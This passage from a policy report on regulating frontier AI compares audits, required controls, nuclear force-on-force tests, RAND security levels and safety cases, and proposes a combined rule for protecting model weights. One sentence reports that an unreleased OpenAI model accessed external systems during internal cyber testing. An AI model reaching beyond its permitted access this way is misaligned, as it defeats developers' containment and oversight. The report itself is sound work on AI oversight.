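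SB 813 follows an idea that Ball (2025) details in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Government authorises several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods. Developers that choose to be certified by one of them gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball argues that competition would let these bodies adapt faster than a single regulator. He wants them to judge whole companies rather than individual models, which change almost weekly. Developers might pick the most lenient body, as New Zealand's builders picked lenient certifiers. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the government would oversee the bodies, but officials would need to recognise a lenient certificate before a disaster exposed it.

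AB 1405 addresses a different problem. It would have auditors register with the state and let the public report misconduct. A register helps people identify auditors, but it doesn't show whether an audit was any good.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore test the effect of a classifier against the developer's wishes. Testing a model would reveal little about who can copy its weights, so officials would have to rely on documents and logs to establish that. The EU's Code of Practice also requires independent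 outside evaluators, but Brundage and colleagues point out that this duty depends on whether signatories can find qualified ones.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, so a company that dismissed its auditor after an unwelcome finding would face only bad publicity. The accord could still make outside audits normal practice.

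Federal law may override the state rules. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October. According to thezvi, it would override significant parts of state law, and he did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei published a five-part plan for legislation in December. If Congress overrides SB 315, the Illinois audits might never take place.

### Who pays the auditor?

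Auditors want to be hired again, so they have a reason to please whoever hires them. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI audits could become "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They would ban lead auditors from holding shares in the company, make auditors wait before moving to or from the firms they audit, and stop auditors from depending too heavily on one client. They also suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay for audits, but they do not choose between these funding options because the evidence is thin. Several of the researchers work for organisations that would carry out the audits, so they have some interest in the industry growing.

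In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report figures just under the legal limit, whatever the true level. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

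The experiment changed several things at once, and repeat measurements may have mattered as much as the changes in payment. Measurements at a chimney are easy to repeat, but an AI audit is harder to repeat because the second auditor needs the same access to the same model.

Auditors can depend on companies for access as well as money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that companies have provided access to their models and tokens, the units of text that users normally pay for. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies affected how it designed the Frontier Risk Report and which redactions it challenged. An unpaid auditor can still lose access. Paying auditors from a central fund would not change that, but a legal right of access, like the Commission's right to evaluate models,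 would.

### A few hundred people

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, while AISI reports more than 100 technical staff. Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded assessments would take some of these people away from the tests they run at developers' request before a model is released.

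Other professions could supply some of the missing labour. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm, including accountants, lawyers and security auditors, and find none that is strong on every criterion. The big accounting firms know how to run a compliance review and keep secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Organisations such as METR understand the models but, at the time of the comparison, had never carried out a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the two, though this would create some confusion over who is responsible for the result.

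The shortage of qualified auditors matters most for checking whether safeguards work. An accountant can learn fairly quickly to check whether two people approved each access to the weights. Judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires a biologist who also understands jailbreaks, and very few people have both skills. A law that required many audits soon would therefore probably lead to more checks of procedure, because the available auditors can do those.

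### Secrets that auditors must keep

Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors take off site. A description of how a developer protects its weights would help a thief, and an auditor's computers may be easier to break into than the developer's. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Working on site reduces this danger, because auditors can read sensitive files on company machines in a supervised room without taking copies.

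Secrecy limits the public more than it limits the auditor. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot judge for themselves which interpretation is right.

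An auditor who has read the full text can say whether the redactions in a published report matter. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted draft of a report on sabotage by its models, so METR could compare them, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Charnock and colleagues would give developers only a narrow right to remove sensitive details and would require evaluators to state whether a removal affects the conclusions. The public would then rely on the auditor's honesty instead of the developer's, so it would matter more who chooses and pays the auditor.

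### Findings that go out of date

A conclusion about one model may not hold for the next, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them fail. They propose reviewing governance once or twice a year, and again after each major release or incident. But there is no agreement on how large a change must be before a finding lapses.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how hard it is for auditors to keep up with new models. METR agreed in November that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had posed little risk, but by then just over 16 weeks had passed. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. METR's separate assessment was more up to date, covering the company's position in October. But it took 11 weeks, and over the summer and autumn Anthropic finished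 a new model about every six weeks.

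## How can required measures and outcome tests be combined?

An outside assessment can go out of date within weeks when a company keeps finishing new models. A required control can stay in place between assessments, and an auditor can check at any time that it is still there. Some regulators therefore ask for both, and they combine them in several ways that differ mainly in who has to prove what.

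### Fences, guards and a mock attack

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described three regulatory approaches in its 2011 recommendations on nuclear security. A government can prescribe the measures an operator must take. It can instead describe the attackers the operator must be able to stop, and let the operator design the defence. Or it can combine the two, for example by prescribing measures for less dangerous material and requiring a proven defence for the material a terrorist would most want.

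The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines required measures with outcome tests. It gives each reactor operator a *design-basis threat*, a mostly secret description of the attackers, equipment and tactics that the plant must be able to defeat. It also requires particular measures. In the years after the September 2001 attacks, its orders led plants to add patrols, guard posts and barriers and to check vehicles further from the buildings. Under the reactor security rule in the eCFR, the online federal regulations, an operator must also demonstrate on request that its guards can carry out the duties in its security plan.

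The main demonstration is a staged assault called a force-on-force exercise. The NRC has run these since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), and since 2005 the law has required them at least once every three years. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how they worked in 2025. Inspectors first walked round the site, assessed the number and positions of the defenders, and used a mock-up of the plant to play through attacks. Then, with help from serving members of the US Special Operations Command, they wrote scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses. Mock attackers tried to reach and "destroy" a target set, the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. One group of guards tried to stop them,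 using electronic equipment to simulate gunfire, while the normal guard force kept protecting the plant.

In 2025 the NRC ran 33 of these exercises, all but a few at power plants, and rated 30 effective. It rated one marginal, meaning the attackers destroyed part of a target set before the guards stopped them, and two ineffective. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

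The early results were much worse. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that the NRC had tested 57 plants by 1998, and mock attackers had caused a simulated meltdown at 27 of them, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. All of these plants were licensed, so they presumably had most of the fixed measures then required. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has campaigned for stricter nuclear security for decades. But he reports that plants have improved significantly since then, and puts the current failure rate at 5 to 10 percent a year.

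The public can see these totals but little else. The NRC describes the individual exercises in a non-public enclosure, because details of how the mock attackers succeeded would help real ones. Every ineffective exercise since 2018 led to a Green finding, the grade for very low significance. Congress gets a classified version of the NRC's summary, but the public one shows only whether a plant's security findings were Green or worse, so somebody living near a plant could easily mistake a failed mock attack for a minor lapse.

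In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff proposed that a failed exercise should no longer count as a finding by itself. They argued that simulations and time-outs can distort the result, and that the labels "effective" and "ineffective" had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. The argument about distortion is weaker than it looks because the NRC already had a label, "indeterminate", for exercises spoiled by an anomaly, and did not apply it to any of the 33 exercises in 2025. The staff also plan to limit how difficult a single scenario can be, using a scoring method that the industry is developing, and to stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate.

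In April 2026, the commissioners approved the staff's changes to how exercises are judged and planned. They also decided that the agency will run its own exercises for one more three-year cycle and then only observe a single exercise that the plant conducts itself, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memo recording the decision. Lyman points out that the staff had not offered this option. When the industry proposed something similar in the 1990s, the head of the testing programme called it "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping".

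In June the NRC (2026) also proposed shifting its physical security requirements "from prescriptive rules to performance-based, risk-informed criteria". There is an argument for each change, since plants already write the scenarios for their emergency drills and fixed rules may not suit new reactor designs. The two changes are harder to defend together, because with fewer fixed measures outsiders would rely more on proof that a plant's defence works, and the plants themselves would soon be producing that proof.

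### A default measure with a way out

Regulators can also prescribe a measure and let a firm depart from it after proving that an alternative works as well. A US rule on storing spent nuclear fuel, as reproduced by FindLaw, lists provisions that an operator must follow as "methods acceptable to NRC" (the Nuclear Regulatory Commission) for protecting the fuel. The agency may authorise other measures case by case. An inspector can check item by item whether an operator follows the list, while an operator who wants an exception has to persuade the agency first.

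Combining required measures with outcome tests suits firms of different sizes. Coglianese and colleagues report that some firms, particularly small ones, would rather follow instructions than pay to work out their own solution. A large firm with its own engineers can afford to look for a better one.

American aviation uses a related design. Until 2017, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) detailed rules for small aeroplanes required the stall warning, which alerts pilots when the wings are about to lose lift, to begin at least 5 knots above the stalling speed. The replacement rule requires a clear warning with enough margin to prevent an accidental stall, but does not specify the number of knots. To show that an aeroplane complies, the manufacturer has to use a *means of compliance* that the FAA has accepted. This is often a technical standard written by a committee that includes manufacturers,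 and it can specify the margin in knots. A manufacturer can propose its own method, but the FAA has to accept it before the manufacturer can rely on it.

The law sets an outcome standard, while most of the detail is in documents that a committee can revise without changing the law. Outsiders can look up which standards the FAA has accepted, but they usually have to buy a copy to read one. A specialist with the flight-test data could check whether an aeroplane met a standard.

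Proving that an alternative works as well as a required measure is difficult because someone has to know how well the required measure works. Suppose a law requires a particular classifier and a developer wants to use a different one. In a test with 1,000 dangerous requests, the required classifier misses 2 and the new one misses 3. With so few misses, the new classifier's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 percentage points lower to 0.5 points higher. If both true miss rates are 0.2 percent, the developer would need to test each classifier on about 25,000 dangerous requests to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the new one's rate is at most 0.1 points higher.

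A developer could run that test on a classifier in about a day, but not on two-party authorization, because nobody can stage thousands of thefts with and without it. A company that wants to replace human approvers with, for example, hardware that never releases the weights to anyone would have to argue its case from engineering principles. The argument might well be right, but the regulator would have to judge it without a measurement.

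### Levels named after the attacker

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should be able to stop, and lists measures for each level. Its descriptions of the attackers are rough but unusually concrete.

| Level | Attackers to withstand | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with several days and up to $1,000 |
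| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person with several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people with a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with years and up to $1 billion |

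RAND's recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can access them, and hiring advanced red teams. An auditor can check such measures, and a red team can use the assumed attacker's budget to judge roughly how hard to try.

RAND's scale also makes it easier to compare companies' promises. Anthropic's 2025 footnote excluded sophisticated insiders from a standard that still covered criminal groups. The scale puts both kinds of attacker in SL3, so if a company claimed SL3 with the same exclusion, readers could see that it was promising less than the full level.

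The weakness is that "SL3" can mean either protection against a class of attacker or a list of measures. If a developer had every listed measure and a red team with $1 million still copied the weights, an auditor using the list would have certified the developer at SL3 even though it did not meet the definition. The definition should take priority because RAND presented its lists as preliminary benchmarks. A regulator that adopted the levels would have to say so, or the developer would cite the list.

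Attackers also get more for their money over time, so a list of measures that was enough against ten people with $1 million in 2024 may not be enough against the same people with the same budget today. A typical successful break-in by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's unguarded test network cost well under the SL1 budget, although RAND's descriptions also cover skill and equipment.

### Arguing from measures to outcome

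A safety case is an argument that links the measures to the outcome. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have already used safety cases, but the debate about using them for frontier AI is still new. British regulators have required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

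A developer arguing that no criminal group could steal its model's weights would start by listing the ways to do it. An employee with permission could copy them, a criminal could take over an employee's account, somebody could alter the software that runs the model, or a copy could leak from a backup. The developer would then claim that its measures block each route, and cite evidence. A log audit supports the claim about employees with permission, and a failed attempt by hired attackers supports the claim about stolen accounts. The developer also has to claim that there are no other routes. This is the hardest claim to support, because the developer can show only that it looked for others.

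All five claims have to be true. If the developer is 95 percent sure of each and they are independent, it should be only about 77 percent sure of the conclusion (0.95^5). A reviewer who is only 80 percent sure that the list of routes is complete, and 95 percent sure of the other four claims, would be about 65 percent sure. The claims are rarely independent in practice, but the calculation shows why a safety case with plausible steps can still have a doubtful conclusion.

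With a safety case, the developer bears the entire burden of proof. A regulator can reject an argument it finds unconvincing without identifying a missing measure, and an auditor can go straight to the weakest claim. The public usually has to rely on a summary. A safety case can also become a formality if nobody involved wants to find a problem, as the Nimrod Review found.

Developers usually make these arguments before they release a model, but some dangers arise earlier. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. It also paused its largest planned training run of that kind while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If OpenAI had needed an approved safety case before starting such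 a run, it would have had to argue in advance that its isolation would hold.

That argument would be difficult to make because there is no finished model to test before training. The developer would have to rely on tests of the isolation, often using earlier models, and on a forecast of the new model's capabilities. A sensible safety case for training would therefore include stopping points. For example, the developer might promise to run hacking tests each week and pause training if the model did better than forecast. Outsiders with access to the test records could check whether the developer had paused.

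### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches over time, starting with closely overseen principles and adding more rules later, though they allow some specific rules from the start. They also call on governments to urgently build up their regulators.

For this plan, Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They also assume that developers can cope with not knowing exactly what a regulator will accept, which seems a safe assumption for a dozen rich companies with large legal departments. Schuett and colleagues concede that anyone who disputes their assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules.

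Assuming that regulators know little is in some tension with relying on them to judge what developers do. The two are compatible up to a point, since an official who could not design a classifier might still notice that a developer had barely tested it. But the first stage depends on that oversight happening. Without it, developers would be in much the same position as New Zealand's builders in the 1990s, who had broad objectives and nobody competent to check whether they met them. A government can loosen its rules and cut its inspections in the same year, as the NRC's decisions in 2026 show.

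The assumption that safety practices are still new also fits some safeguards better than others. Classifiers for AI models are only a few years old, but banks and armed forces used two-person control long before there were model weights to protect. Lawmakers could reasonably require two-person control now and leave the design of classifiers to developers for a few more years.

### A combined rule for model weights

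No regulator has adopted the following rule, but it could be built from parts that already exist.

- **Required control.** Two people from different teams approve each human access to the weights. The developer lists every software account that is exempt, and a second engineer reviews each change to that software.
- **Log audit.** Every quarter an independent auditor checks 299 randomly drawn access records and all emergency overrides, and compares the log with the storage system's own count of file reads.
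- **Attack test.** Once a year, a team chosen by the regulator has eight weeks to copy a decoy file that the developer stores and protects exactly like the weights. The team starts with an ordinary employee's login. The regulator fixes the budget and the definition of success in advance.

A clean sample of that size would make a breach rate above 1 percent unlikely. The attack team looks for problems that would not appear in the log, such as a software flaw that bypasses the approval step. Criminals often trick people into revealing passwords, so giving the team a login saves it weeks of trying to do the same. The decoy keeps a successful team from obtaining the real weights, but it works only if the security staff do not know which file it is.

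The audit and the test also make each other more informative. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a team like this could steal the weights, and that if it could, it would succeed within eight weeks 60 percent of the time. If the team fails, the outsider should lower the first estimate to about 29 percent, and after a second failure a year later, to about 14 percent. These figures assume that the defences have stayed the same, and the quarterly audits provide some evidence that they have.

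The rule also has to say what happens when the two checks disagree.

| Log audit | Attack test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The developer may state that it meets the standard for a year, or until it makes a major change to its storage |
| Fail | Pass | A violation. The developer pays a penalty and repairs the control, and cannot use the test result as a defence |
| Pass | Fail | The developer has 30 days to close the route, and a different team attacks again within 90 days. Until the developer passes, it may not claim to meet the standard or store a more capable model |
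| Fail | Fail | A violation. Human access to the weights stops, except for repairs, until the developer passes both checks |

The third row is the difficult one. The developer did everything the rule prescribed, so fining it for the result seems unfair. A heavy fine would also give it a strong reason to argue for easier tests. The NRC's staff reported disputes of that kind even though a failed exercise led only to a Green finding. But if a failed test had no consequences, managers could ignore it. The rule therefore penalises a developer that misses the deadline for closing the route or fails again in the same way.

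The regulator should then tell other developers about the route in confidence, and add a measure against it to the required list if they might have the same weakness. Once the developer has closed the route, the regulator would publish both results without describing the method. The public would learn which company had failed and whether it had fixed the problem, which is more information than people living near a nuclear plant can get.

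### Objections to doing both

Using both kinds of check takes more resources than using one. Mock attacks accounted for about 131 of the 287 hours a year that the NRC nominally spent on security inspections at each plant. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the new programme keeps the same goals and uses about half the resources. The agency also estimates that the rule it proposed in June, which covers guards, drug testing and other matters, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

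For frontier AI, the shortage of skilled testers is probably a bigger obstacle than money. A regulator could test only the few developers whose models would be most dangerous if stolen. It could also skip a year's test for a developer that had passed twice and changed little, though it would then learn of any new weakness later.

Disputes over equivalence would be harder to avoid. A developer with unusual systems would eventually ask to replace the required control, and it would know far more about the replacement than the regulator would. The regulator could require the attack team to try both, but if the team fails against both, the regulator still can't tell which is stronger. Each exception also makes companies harder to compare. The regulator could publish the replacements it accepts, as the FAA does with technical standards, so that a second developer need not repeat the argument and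 critics could see any pattern of leniency. It would still have to rely on judgement in the first case.

A more serious worry is that a company will use a passed checklist to excuse a failed test. After a theft, its lawyers could tell a court that it had every control the law required, and a judge might accept this as evidence of reasonable care. Its press office could truthfully announce a clean independent audit in the same month that the attack team got in. Lawmakers can deal with the legal problem by stating that a passed audit is no defence for failing to repair a known weakness. Publishing the audit and test results together on one page would help with misleading publicity.

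Good results can also become a reason to check less. The NRC's staff recommended inspecting plants' control of nuclear material only "as needed" because plants had done well over the past ten years, and the commissioners agreed. The commissioners also cut cybersecurity inspections from every two years to every three, although cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. The staff explained that a new requirement naturally produces many findings at first and that compliance has since improved. Total findings did fall by almost half in a year. The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines, but with fewer inspections the staff will take longer to notice a decline.
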